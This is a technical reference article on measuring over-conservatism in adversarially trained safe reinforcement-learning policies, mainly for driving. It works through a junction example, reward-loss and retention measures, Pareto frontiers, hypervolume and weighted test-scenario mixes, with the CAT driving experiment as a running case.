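# Measuring over-conservatism in adversarially trained safe reinforcement-learning policies

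## What over-conservatism is and how adversarial training can cause it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. Over many attempts, called episodes, training adjusts the policy, which is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. A policy trained on reward alone can endanger people. For example, if a delivery robot earns reward for speed, the policy that earns the most reward will pass too close to pedestrians whenever that is faster. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which counts safety violations such as collisions, and trains the policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a budget.

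A policy that stays within its safety budget in the simulator may exceed it elsewhere, because sensors drift, parts wear out, and other drivers behave in ways not seen in the training data. Researchers therefore often train the policy against an adversary, a second process that picks disturbances or scenarios in which the policy does badly. This can lower the safety cost in hard situations, but it can also produce a policy that gives up much of its task in ordinary ones, or that does not move at all. Researchers call such a policy over-conservative. Using the term assumes that there is some right amount of caution, which papers often don't specify.

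### Reward, cost and the budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states a system can be in, the actions open to the policy, a transition model (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward and a cost for each step, and a budget d. Write P₀ for the transition model of ordinary, or nominal, conditions. For a policy π, let R(π, P₀) be the expected total reward in an episode and C(π, P₀) the expected total cost. The task is to

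maximise R(π, P₀) subject to C(π, P₀) ≤ d.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the safety constraint as a limit on the summed cost of an episode. Other authors discount later costs, which changes the calculation but not the argument. Both versions limit an average over episodes, so a single episode may exceed the limit as long as others come in under it.

Driving researchers often subtract the cost from the reward and maximise the difference. In *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the reward is the distance gained toward the destination minus a fixed penalty for a collision. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) argues against merging the two, because the penalty is a guess at how to weigh harm against progress, a good guess takes close knowledge of the task, and the resulting single number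 is hard to interpret. This last point matters a good deal for over-conservatism, because with separate numbers an engineer can distinguish a policy that drives well from one that avoids harm by hardly driving.

### A constraint that must hold against an adversary

In the adversarial version the policy must stay within its budget under every disturbance in some set U:

maximise R(π, P₀) subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U.

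*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) sets out this objective and a stricter one in which the reward is also the worst case over U. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter one.

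The disturbances vary. Mankowitz and colleagues change the physics of a simulated robot, such as the length of its thigh. Liu and colleagues alter the policy's observations within a small range and leave the environment unchanged. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, make the adversary a second policy that reacts to the first. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where another driver may block the car if it pushes in, and others may speed up and close the gap if it hesitates.

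Suppose that U contains P₀, so that the adversary can choose to do nothing. Then every policy that meets the budget throughout U also meets it in ordinary conditions, but a policy that is safe in ordinary conditions can be unsafe under attack. The policies that satisfy the adversarial constraint are therefore a subset of those that satisfy the ordinary one, so adding the adversary can lower the best nominal reward or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This holds whatever the training maximises, so it covers the stricter objective as well. The argument fails if U leaves out ordinary conditions, because a policy could then meet the budget throughout U and still exceed it in ordinary conditions.

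The same problem arises in optimisation generally, where the performance a solution loses in the nominal scenario by hedging against all the others is called the price of robustness. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) takes the term from Bertsimas and Sim and applies it to chemical plants.

### Why trained policies can still gain

The subset argument concerns the best policies that exist. Training rarely finds them, with or without an adversary, and adversarial training can improve a policy that falls well short of them, even in ordinary conditions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports an example. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy against traffic that keeps adapting to the policy's current weaknesses. On plain replays of recorded traffic, policies trained this way earned a reward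 of 49.6, against 42.9 for policies trained on replays alone. They also completed more of the route (74% against 69%) and had a lower cost (0.480 against 0.588). All these figures are averages over six learning algorithms.

Training against hostile drivers can help a policy drive among ordinary ones. A likely reason is that recorded traffic contains few close calls, and a policy trained on a limited amount of it overfits. The gap between training and test performance narrowed when ADV-0's adversary could adapt, which fits that explanation. Braking for a car that cuts in is also useful in ordinary traffic.

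Imperfect training can have the opposite effect. A common method penalizes cost with a weight, which it raises while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowers while the policy is under it. In the ordinary constrained problem, under mild conditions, searching over weights in this way gives the same optimal value as solving the original problem, a property called strong duality. Ma and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions whose adversarial version lacks this property. Ganguly and colleagues trace the difficulty to the adversary. The disturbance that reduces reward most need not be the one that raises cost most, so a single adversary attacking a weighted combination of the two may choose the wrong disturbance. Ma and colleagues note that training with weights may still reach a good policy, but strong duality no longer guarantees the optimal value. A shortfall in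 nominal reward can thus come partly from the constraint and partly from the search over weights.

Some recent methods try to bound the shortfall directly. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning of a motion planner with a penalty that applies only when nominal performance drops more than a set margin below that of a reference planner. The method also keeps the new planner close to the reference, which guarantees a minimum level of performance in each scene but also limits how much the planner can improve.

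### A worked example: the junction

Suppose a car must cross a junction. It earns a reward of 10 for crossing and 0 for waiting. A collision has a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0.05 per episode. For simplicity, the car earns the 10 even if it collides while crossing. The probability that a crossing causes a collision is 0.01 in ordinary traffic and 0.20 under the adversary. The policy cannot distinguish the two kinds of traffic, so it can only choose q, the share of episodes in which it crosses.

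If the constraint applies in ordinary traffic, the expected cost is 0.01q. This is at most 0.01, well within the budget of 0.05, so the best policy always crosses and earns 10. If the constraint applies under the adversary, the expected cost is 0.20q, so q can be at most 0.25 and the best policy crosses a quarter of the time. In ordinary traffic, that policy earns 2.5 instead of 10, at an expected cost of 0.0025, or 5% of its budget.

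A constraint on average cost permits and rewards a car that decides at random whether to wait or cross at a junction, though no one wants a car that does this. Liu and colleagues prove the general result for problems in which some policy could earn more reward by exceeding the budget. If a policy may pick at random, at the start of each episode, which of two behaviours to follow, then the optimal policy uses exactly its full budget. Their proof mixes a policy that is under the budget with a more rewarding one that is over it. In this example, the first is waiting, with cost 0, and the second is crossing under attack, with cost 0.20. The share of crossing is then (0.05 − 0) / (0.20 − 0), again a quarter.

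The size of the loss depends heavily on the budget. The rewards below are those that the best policy earns in ordinary traffic.

| Cost budget | Constraint holds in ordinary traffic | Constraint holds under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a generous budget, the adversary makes no difference. With a zero budget, neither the adversarially constrained policy nor the ordinary one ever moves, because every crossing carries some risk. The adversary is therefore not the reason the constrained policy stays at the junction.

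The example also shows how a policy can stop altogether while its budget still allows some movement. Suppose that training penalizes each collision. Under the adversary, crossing and waiting are equally good at a penalty of 50, because 0.20 × 50 = 10. In ordinary traffic, they are equally good at a penalty of 1,000. At any penalty between these two values, the ordinarily trained policy always crosses and the adversarially trained one always waits. For the adversarially trained policy to cross a quarter of the time, the penalty must be exactly 50 and the policy must settle on the right mixture of crossing and waiting, which is hard to achieve in a noisy training run.

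### Justified caution and over-conservatism

Whether the policy that crosses a quarter of the time is too cautious depends on the traffic it meets. If the traffic is always as bad as the adversary, the policy is not too cautious, because any policy that crosses more often breaks the budget. If the traffic is always ordinary, the policy is giving up three quarters of the available reward. It behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour alone can't show whether it is too cautious.

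A policy is over-conservative if, on the mix of scenarios it will face, another policy could earn more reward within the same cost budget. Whether a policy is over-conservative therefore depends on the mix, the budget and what other policies achieve.

How over-conservative a policy is judged to be depends on how often the test traffic is hostile. If one episode in five has hostile traffic, a policy that always crosses has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048. That is within the budget, so the cautious policy forgoes 7.5 out of 10. If half the episodes are hostile, a policy can cross at most about 48% of the time without exceeding the budget, for a reward of 4.8. The cautious policy still earns 2.5, so it is still over-conservative, but by a smaller amount. The loss vanishes only when every episode is hostile. Choosing the weights is therefore a large part of building a realistic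 test.

What other policies achieve matters just as much. Suppose a policy can tell hostile traffic from ordinary traffic, for example by watching how fast the other cars approach. It can always cross in ordinary traffic and cross a quarter of the time in hostile traffic. It meets the adversarial constraint and still earns the full 10 in ordinary traffic, so the constraint does not lower the best nominal reward. On the half-and-half mix it earns 6.25 at a cost of 0.03. The cautious policy was the best the constraint allowed only among policies that could not tell the two kinds of traffic apart. An adversary that can disguise hostile traffic as ordinary, similar to the false observations used by Liu and colleagues, removes the new policy's advantage.

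Low cost, by contrast, is weak evidence of over-conservatism. The policy that always crosses in ordinary traffic uses only a fifth of its cost budget and gives up nothing, because there is no further reward to gain. On a simulated walking robot, the adversarially constrained policies of Mankowitz and colleagues ended well below the cost limit, and they remark that such methods "may find an overly conservative solution". That is possible, but with DMPO as the learning algorithm, the variant trained to be robust in both reward and cost earned 752 against 599 for the ordinary constrained policy, averaged over disturbed versions of all six tasks that were kept out of training. It also exceeded the cost limit by less, 0.10 against 0.19. The ordinary policy therefore offers no better trade-off between reward and cost on a mix of those disturbances.

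An experiment by Liu and colleagues is a less clear case of over-conservatism. In one of their tasks, a simulated car earns reward for driving in a circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. Without any attack, the ordinary constrained policy earned 447, and the policy trained against a cost-raising adversary earned 270. A third policy, trained with random noise in its observations, earned 430 at an average cost of 0.06, so most of the lost reward could be earned with almost no safety cost. Under attack, however, the third policy's cost rose to 71, while the adversarially trained policy's rose only to 1.4. Someone who expects no attacks should therefore regard the adversarially trained policy as far too cautious, but someone who expects constant attacks should regard the other two policies as useless.

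### What usually goes wrong in training

An adversary that is too strong, especially early in training, can defeat the policy before it has learned the task, so Liu and colleagues widen the range of false observations gradually. Some training scenarios are unsolvable because every available action ends in a violation. These scenarios keep the measured cost above the budget whatever the policy does, so the penalty on cost keeps rising until even the 1% risk of an ordinary crossing outweighs the reward. Too large a share of adversarial episodes fits the policy to a mix of conditions it will seldom meet. At the junction, crossing every time exceeds the cost budget once hostile traffic makes up more than about 21% of training.

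These causes overlap, and the evidence for separating them is limited. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), three of eight runs got stuck in poor policies when the adversary acted throughout data collection at a fixed, high strength, compared with a typical two of eight. A difference of one run could easily be chance. When the adversary still acted throughout but grew stronger over time, every run learned stably, so its presence alone did not cause the failures.

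A policy can also stop moving for reasons unrelated to an adversary. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that lowered only the cost limit in constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe-learning algorithm. The policy grew more cautious with each reduction, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned nothing of the task and stayed still. The proposed explanation is that heavy penalties early in training left a bias that later experience did not undo.

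Over-conservatism may also arise because parts of the training objective conflict. Liu and colleagues tried a defence that teaches a policy to act on a falsified observation as it would on the true one, and paired it with an adversary that seeks out observations promising high reward. The combination in effect trained the policy to treat promising situations like mediocre ones. On a task in which a simulated drone must fly fast between two boundaries, it earned a reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for the ordinary constrained policy. Its cost was zero with or without an attack, so a ranking by cost alone would have put it first.

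## Measuring the reward lost for each reduction in cost

The basic comparison is between two policies that differ only in whether an adversary took part in training. Write A for the adversarially trained policy and B for its ordinary counterpart, with the same algorithm, budget and amount of training. A tester runs both on the same held-out scenarios and averages the reward R and the cost C over episodes. With d for the cost budget, the usual measures are:

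| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nominal reward loss | R(B) − R(A), in ordinary conditions |
| Cost reduction | C(B) − C(A), on a stated set of scenarios |
| Loss ratio | nominal reward loss / cost reduction |
| Reward retention | R(A) / R(B), in ordinary conditions |
| Budget use | C(A) / d |

The loss ratio is the reward that A loses for each unit of cost it avoids. It depends on the conditions under which the tester measures cost. The cautious policy at the junction loses 7.5 units of reward, or 1,000 per collision avoided in ordinary traffic and 50 per collision avoided under the adversary.

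B also has to train under the same budget as A for the comparison to isolate the effect of the adversary. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) divided each policy's reward by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained with no regard for cost. A version of PPO that adjusts a penalty to meet the budget kept 24% of that reward, averaged over 18 simulated robot tasks. This figure reflects the effect of having a budget at all.

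### Budget use

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports cost as a fraction of the budget, adding a small constant to both the cost and the budget to avoid dividing by zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses this measure, and counts a policy as safe if the fraction averages at most 1.

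A policy can pass that test while earning almost no reward. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compares methods that learn from recorded data. One of them, CPQ, stayed within budget on four tasks, but on three of them its reward collapsed while its cost was near zero. Another, COptiDICE, stayed within budget on two tasks and earned 23 to 36% less reward than a policy that imitates all the data.

As at the junction, a policy's low budget use is weak evidence of over-conservatism until it is compared with a second policy. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a set of simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25. On two tasks, an algorithm called SACLag ended at costs of 5.4 and 0.4, or 22% and 2% of the budget. PPOLag used most of the budget on the same tasks and earned more reward, so SACLag was forgoing reward. On the easiest level of two other tasks, even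 PPO without any constraint ended within the budget, so unused budget means little there.

### The CAT driving experiment

An older driving experiment, the 2023 test of CAT by Zhang and colleagues, shows how these measures behave on real results. They loaded 500 scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into a driving simulator, trained on 400 of them and kept 100 for testing. Each scene lasts nine seconds. Every policy learned from scratch with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous controls such as steering and braking. Only the training traffic differed:

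- **Replay:** the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths.
- **Rule-based attacks:** a hand-written rule bends one vehicle's path so that it passes through points on the tested car's planned route.
- **Open-loop attacks:** before training starts, one vehicle gets a path that collides with the tested car's recorded path. The attack does not change as the policy learns.
- **Closed-loop attacks:** this is CAT itself. During training, a motion predictor proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle, and CAT picks one that is both plausible and likely to hit the car, judging by the policy's five most recent runs in that scene.

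Route completion is the proxy for reward here, and crash rate is the proxy for cost. Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on the 100 held-out scenes, first with the logged traffic and then with attacks that CAT had added.

| Training traffic | Completion, logged traffic | Crash rate, logged traffic | Completion, under attack | Crash rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 72.91% | 19.89% | 63.48% | 43.33% |
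| Rule-based attacks | 62.42% | 15.61% | 56.68% | 30.31% |
| Open-loop attacks | 68.89% | 17.15% | 63.48% | 36.96% |
| Closed-loop attacks | 72.47% | 13.43% | 67.62% | 28.15% |

With the replay policy as B, the formulas give:

| Training traffic | Completion lost, in points | Crash reduction, in points | Loss ratio | Retention | Loss ratio, counting crashes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
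| Rule-based attacks | 10.49 | 4.28 | 2.5 | 86% | 0.81 |
| Open-loop attacks | 4.02 | 2.74 | 1.5 | 94% | 0.63 |
| Closed-loop attacks | 0.44 | 6.46 | 0.07 | 99% | 0.03 |

Rule-based training lowered route completion by about 2.5 points for each point it cut from the crash rate, while closed-loop training (CAT) lowered it by about 0.07. Zhang and colleagues call the rule-based policy over-conservative. They argue that CAT's attacks stay close to how people drive, so its policy does not learn to drive cautiously to avoid events that seldom happen.

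The results under attack deserve less weight than those on logged traffic. CAT generated the attacks separately for each policy, so the four policies did not face the same test. The test attacks also came from the generator that the closed-loop policy had trained against, so that policy had already trained on this kind of attack, though not on these scenes. The published table lists 63.48% ± 1.46% for both the replay and the open-loop policy. Both the average and the spread are unlikely to match to the second decimal, so one entry may be a copying error, which would not affect the logged-traffic results.

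### When the ratio and the retention mislead

The loss ratio becomes useless when the cost reduction is near zero. If rule-based training had lowered the crash rate by 0.1 points, the same loss of completion would have given a ratio of 105. The crash rates on logged traffic have a spread of one to two points, so a ratio based on such a small difference is mostly noise.

A negative ratio is worse because it can mean two opposite things. The ADV-0 policies described earlier gained 6.7 reward and cut cost by 0.108, a ratio of about −62. A policy that lost 6.7 reward and raised cost by 0.108 would have the same ratio. Printing the two differences next to the ratio, or dropping the ratio, avoids this ambiguity.

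Retention depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. The cautious policy at the junction retains 2.5 out of 10, or 25%. If every episode added a fixed 10 points, the policy would retain 12.5 out of 20, or 62.5%, without driving any differently. Retention is also meaningless when rewards are negative. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses retention effectively on one task, where two methods cut cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the baseline's reward. On another task, a method cut cost by 88% and ended with a reward of −14.12, so its retention would be a negative percentage.

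A better zero is the reward of a do-nothing policy, which stays still throughout. The corrected retention is

(R(A) − R(idle)) / (R(B) − R(idle)),

and a fixed bonus cancels out of it. Route completion needs no correction, since a car that never moves completes none of the route. Many benchmarks instead rescale reward so that the lowest recorded episode scores 0 and the highest scores 1. This gives everyone the same scale, but the worst recorded episode may be much worse than standing still, and a policy that does nothing can then get a respectable score.

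### Frontiers from sweeping the budget

All of these measures compare two policies. With more than two, it helps to rule out those that are dominated by another. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and cost and better on at least one. The policies that no other tested policy dominates form the Pareto frontier.

On logged traffic, the closed-loop policy completes more of the route and crashes less than the rule-based and open-loop policies, so it dominates both. The replay policy stays on the frontier only because it completes 0.44 points more of the route, which is much less than the spread of about two points on each figure. Under attack, the closed-loop policy dominates all three. If the published numbers are exact, it also dominates the replay policy on any mix of scenarios in which more than about 10% contain an attack.

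A tester draws a frontier for a single training method by training it at several budgets and plotting reward against measured cost. The plot uses measured cost instead of the budget because policies often miss their budgets. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each budget, and tightening the budget by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained.

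Theory predicts this bend. Mixing two policies at random, as in the junction example, reaches any point on the straight line between them, so the best attainable frontier never falls below that line. The loss ratio therefore rises as cost falls. Of two policies on the same frontier, the safer one will have the worse ratio, even though neither gives up reward unnecessarily.

Sweeping the cost limit does not always produce a frontier. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on motor power. One algorithm, CPO, earned lower reward under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones, as expected. Another, CUP, played least accurately under the loosest limit. Neither algorithm met the strictest limit. A tester who had tried CUP at only two limits could have reached very different conclusions depending on which two they chose.

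Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, found no trade-off between reward and cost in a racing task. At cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35, with one run each, their baseline's rewards were 63.8, 63.8 and 63.9, at costs of 42.5, 40.7 and 46.5. Their method's reward was 31.8 at a cost of 22.5, and they conclude that it lies off the baseline's frontier. I don't think the sweep can support that, since the baseline never came near a cost of 22.5.

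The reward probably stayed flat because training added a bonus at every step for how closely the camera image matched descriptions of good driving. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and 1,000 steps per episode, an average match of 0.62 would supply 62 of the 63.8 points regardless of how the car drove. The same algorithm without the bonus earned 0.7, and the paper's method averaged 0.07 on held-out tests.

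Some researchers vary the weight on cost instead of the budget. *SHAPO* (2026) varies the starting value of that weight for several algorithms, with and without its modification, and reports a better frontier with the modification in every setting. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two policies, which may use a setting that favors one method.

### Comparing at matched cost

A matched-cost comparison is the most direct test for over-conservatism. The tester varies a setting of each method, picks the versions with the same measured cost, and compares their rewards. If no two versions match exactly, the tester can interpolate between neighbouring versions of one method, since choosing between them at random would achieve the interpolated values on average. The tester should match costs on tuning scenarios and make the final comparison on held-out ones.

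*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small example to test two rules that steer a policy away from actions with a high predicted cost. The first penalizes all predicted cost, and the second penalizes only the part that would exceed the remaining budget. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the first rule earned a reward of 0.647 at a cost of 2.043, and the second earned 0.780 at 1.816. Raising the first rule's strength to 1.0 reduced its cost to 1.833, close to the second rule's, and its reward to 0.633. The second rule therefore earned about 23% more reward at a similar cost. The first rule keeps avoiding cost even when plenty of budget is left, with little benefit.

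The most useful comparison for adversarial training is ordinary training under a tighter cost budget. The tester lowers B's budget until B's cost on the scenario mix equals A's. If B still earns more reward than A, a stricter budget would have achieved the same safety without an adversary and with less lost reward.

The CAT experiment can't show how much reward is lost for each reduction in cost. Zhang and colleagues trained on a penalised reward, with penalties of 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road, and set no budget. Budget use is therefore undefined, and each pipeline gives only one point on a curve of reward against cost that has not been measured. *HASARD* (2025) varied the penalty weight in a similar set-up from 0.1 to 2.0 and got a wide range of trade-offs, but found that the method could not be made to meet a chosen budget. A replay policy with a heavier crash penalty might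 match the closed-loop policy's crash rate of 13.43%. Its route completion at that crash rate would be the right figure to compare with the closed-loop policy's 72.47%.

Even when policies have the same cost, one badly tuned setting can cause a threefold gap in reward. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of PPOLag and two similar algorithms rose from 25–34 to about 81, while PPOLag's cost generally stayed close to the budget across such changes.

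The cost level at which methods are compared also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost budget of 20 to every task in a benchmark, and on two of them the reward of all four methods fell to near zero. Comparing methods on those tasks at that budget would not distinguish a good method from a bad one. Frontiers can also cross, so that one method earns more reward at low cost and the other at high cost. Matching costs at two or three levels guards against both problems but takes much more training. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many methods need a separately trained model for each budget.

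### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole frontier to one number. The tester picks a reference point with a low reward r\* and a high cost c\*, and measures the area between it and the frontier. If the frontier policies have costs c₁ < … < cₙ and rewards r₁ < … < rₙ, the area is

H = Σ (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ)(rᵢ − r\*), with cₙ₊₁ = c\*.

A larger area is better, but the ranking can depend on the reference point. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set of solutions has an area of 44 and another has 40, but moving the reference point changes the areas to 48 and 49. The ranking of the rule-based and open-loop policies in the CAT experiment also reverses. For a single policy, the area is a rectangle. The open-loop policy has the larger area, 0.571 against 0.527, when the reference point is 0% completion and a 100% crash rate, but the rule-based policy has the larger area, 0.027 against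 0.020, when the reference crash rate is 20%.

Researchers commonly place the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a margin of a tenth of the range and warns that any solution outside the reference point adds nothing to the area. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recalculates the area with several reference points to check that its ranking holds, and this check takes little effort once the policies exist. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), rescaling reward or cost can also change the result, as can the measure's bias toward the middle of the frontier.

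Hypervolume has a more basic problem as a measure of over-conservatism. Ray and colleagues point out that safety requirements usually have a level below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, but for a given reward, hypervolume keeps increasing as cost falls below that level. Suppose the budget is 25 and the reference point is a cost of 25 and a reward of 0. A policy that earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 20 has an area of 50, and one that earns 6 at a cost of 5 has an area of 120. Both are within budget, but the more cautious policy scores more than twice as high while earning 40% less reward.

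*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports expected utility, which averages a weighted sum of the objectives over many possible weights. It needs no reference point, but it requires choosing the weights, and it too counts cost reductions beyond what the budget requires as improvements. The highest reward among the policies within budget is more useful here, though it is a cruder measure.

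### Crashes that end the episode

Route completion and crash rate are not independent. Zhang and colleagues assume in their derivation that a collision ends the episode, so a car that crashes covers none of the remaining route. A policy that crashes less will then complete more of the route even if its driving is otherwise unchanged, and this gain can mask a loss from caution. Write p for the crash rate, F for the average completion in crash-free episodes and K for the average completion in episodes that end in a crash. Then

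average completion = (1 − p) × F + p × K.

The CAT table gives the average and p, but neither F nor K. Suppose cars that crash have covered 40% of the route on average. F is then 81.1% for the replay policy and 77.5% for the closed-loop policy. The gap grows from 0.44 to 3.6 points, and the loss ratio from 0.07 to 0.55. Closed-loop training still looks much better than rule-based training, whose F would be 66.6%, but its loss in route completion no longer looks negligible.

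F can be at most the average completion divided by 1 − p, whatever K is, because K cannot be negative. That limit is 91% for replay, 84% for closed-loop training, 83% for open-loop training and 74% for rule-based training. The rule-based policy therefore left at least a quarter of the route uncovered on average in its crash-free episodes, which cannot be due to crashes.

Papers should report completion among crash-free episodes next to the overall average. The crash-free figure is also biased, because a reckless policy crashes in the hard scenes, so its crash-free episodes are mostly easy ones. A fairer comparison of two policies uses only the scenes in which neither crashed.

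A cost that counts only collisions also misses other failures. The CAT table doesn't report how often each policy leaves the road, although the training reward penalised this ten times as heavily as a collision. A policy that swerves off the road to avoid other cars would crash less and might complete less of its route, so in the table it would look the same as a cautious policy. The rule-based policy may have learned to hang back, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or to swerve. We would need its off-road rate and speed to tell which.

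## Building a held-out mix of realistic scenarios

In the CAT experiment, each policy has one crash rate in logged traffic and another in traffic that contains an attacker. A real car will meet both kinds of traffic, so to judge whether a policy is over-conservative, a tester has to average such results, weighted by how often the car will meet each kind.

### From conditions of use to a weighted average

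Building the mix starts with a description of where the policy will operate. For a car, this covers the roads, speeds, weather and other road users. For a robot arm, it covers things like payload, friction and wear. If the description leaves out cyclists, the test will too, and a policy that slows down for them will look too cautious.

The tester then lists the kinds of scenario that occur under those conditions. Driving researchers can use the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's classification of situations that precede crashes. Xu, Ding and colleagues, in *SafeBench*, took eight of these for a simulated test, including unprotected left turns and cars that run red lights, and laid out ten routes for each. A test for over-conservatism also needs situations that rarely lead to a crash, such as pulling away when the light turns green, because an overly cautious policy may lose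 most of its reward in them.

The next step is to estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs, in the same unit as the test episodes. Xu and colleagues put the rate of safety-critical situations at about one per 30,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour, a nine-second scene like those in the CAT experiment covers 0.075 miles, so such a situation would occur about once in 400,000 scenes.

Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to these frequencies. Zhang and colleagues chose 500 scenes with complex interactions, so even their logged traffic is probably harder to handle than average traffic. SafeBench began with 3,140 generated scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four trial policies crashed.

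Within each kind, the tester draws scenarios at random, with different starting speeds, gaps and road layouts. Scenes cut from the same recording should all go to training or all go to the test, since otherwise the test will contain near-copies of training scenes. The number of scenarios drawn from each kind doesn't have to match its frequency, because the weights correct for that. If kind h has weight wₕ, the weights add up to 1, and the tester draws nₕ scenarios xₕ₁, xₕ₂ and so on from that kind, the estimated reward of policy π is

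R̂(π) = Σₕ wₕ × (1/nₕ) Σᵢ R(π, xₕᵢ).

The estimated cost has the same form, with C in place of R. A plain average gives every kind of scenario equal weight, so averaging the eight SafeBench kinds assumes that a car meets a red-light runner as often as it makes a right turn. Papers that report each kind separately let readers apply their own weights.

### Oversampling rare events

A tester who drew scenes at their natural frequency would wait a long time for a dangerous one. The alternative is to draw from a distribution q in which dangerous scenes are common, and then to scale each result by how much more or less likely the scene is in real use. This is importance sampling. With p for the real distribution,

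R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × R(π, xᵢ).

Suppose that 1% of the traffic at the junction is hostile, but the tester uses hostile traffic in half of 1,000 test episodes. The policy that always crosses would have about 5 collisions in the 500 ordinary episodes and 100 in the 500 hostile ones. The raw collision rate would be 0.105, about twice the budget of 0.05. To match the real traffic mix, each ordinary episode should be weighted by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and each hostile one by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The corrected rate is (5 × 1.98 + 100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.0119, well within the budget.

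The correction works only if q gives some probability to every scene that occurs in real use and affects the result. It also becomes noisy when a few scenes have very large ratios, because those scenes then dominate the average. Xu and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that importance sampling may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems. This can happen when q almost never produces the situation in which the policy fails. The estimate then omits those failures but still looks precise.

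Attack generators like CAT don't fit the formula, because CAT picks the most dangerous of its 32 candidate paths and the other 31 have no chance of appearing in the test. A tester can treat the attacks as a separate kind of scenario and assign it a weight, but that weight is a judgement about how often such attacks occur. Another option is to draw one of the 32 paths at random, favouring the dangerous ones. The motion predictor gives each path a probability, so the tester would know the ratio p/q, at least to the extent that the predictor is right about human drivers.

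### How the weights decide the verdict

The CAT figures show how much the result depends on the weights. This reference's own calculation compares the policy trained against rule-based attacks with the policy trained on plain replay. Each policy's score is its route completion minus k times its crash rate, both in percentage points, where k is the number of points of completion that offset one point of crash rate.

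On logged traffic, the rule-based policy completes 10.49 points less of the route and crashes 4.28 points less often. Under attack, it completes 6.80 points less and crashes 13.02 points less often. With k = 1, its advantage over the replay policy is

- 4.28 − 10.49 = −6.21 on logged traffic, and
- 13.02 − 6.80 = +6.22 under attack.

If a share w of the scenarios contains an attack, the two policies tie when 6.21 × (1 − w) = 6.22 × w, so w = 6.21 / 12.43, or about 50%. With k = 2, the advantages are 8.56 − 10.49 = −1.93 without an attack and 26.04 − 6.80 = +19.24 with one, so the policies tie at w = 1.93 / 21.17, or about 9%.

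| Value of one point of crash rate, in points of completion (k) | Share of attacks above which rule-based training wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never wins |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 2.5 | wins at any share |

The same eight published numbers support either verdict, depending on how common dangerous scenes are assumed to be and on k, the number of points of completion that one point of crash rate is worth. Neither value comes from the experiment. If roughly one scene in 400,000 is dangerous, the result depends only on k, and rule-based training wins only if k is above about 2.45. Many people would set k far higher.

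These thresholds are rough. They depend on the replay policy's completion under attack, which may be a misprint. If the true figure were three points lower or higher, the threshold for k = 1 would change from 50% to 40% or 66%, while the 9% threshold for k = 2 would stay between 8% and 11%. Ordinary noise has a larger effect. The rule-based policy's completion on logged traffic has a spread of about four points, and moving it by that much in either direction shifts the threshold to 26% or 62% for k = 1 and to zero or 24% for k = 2.

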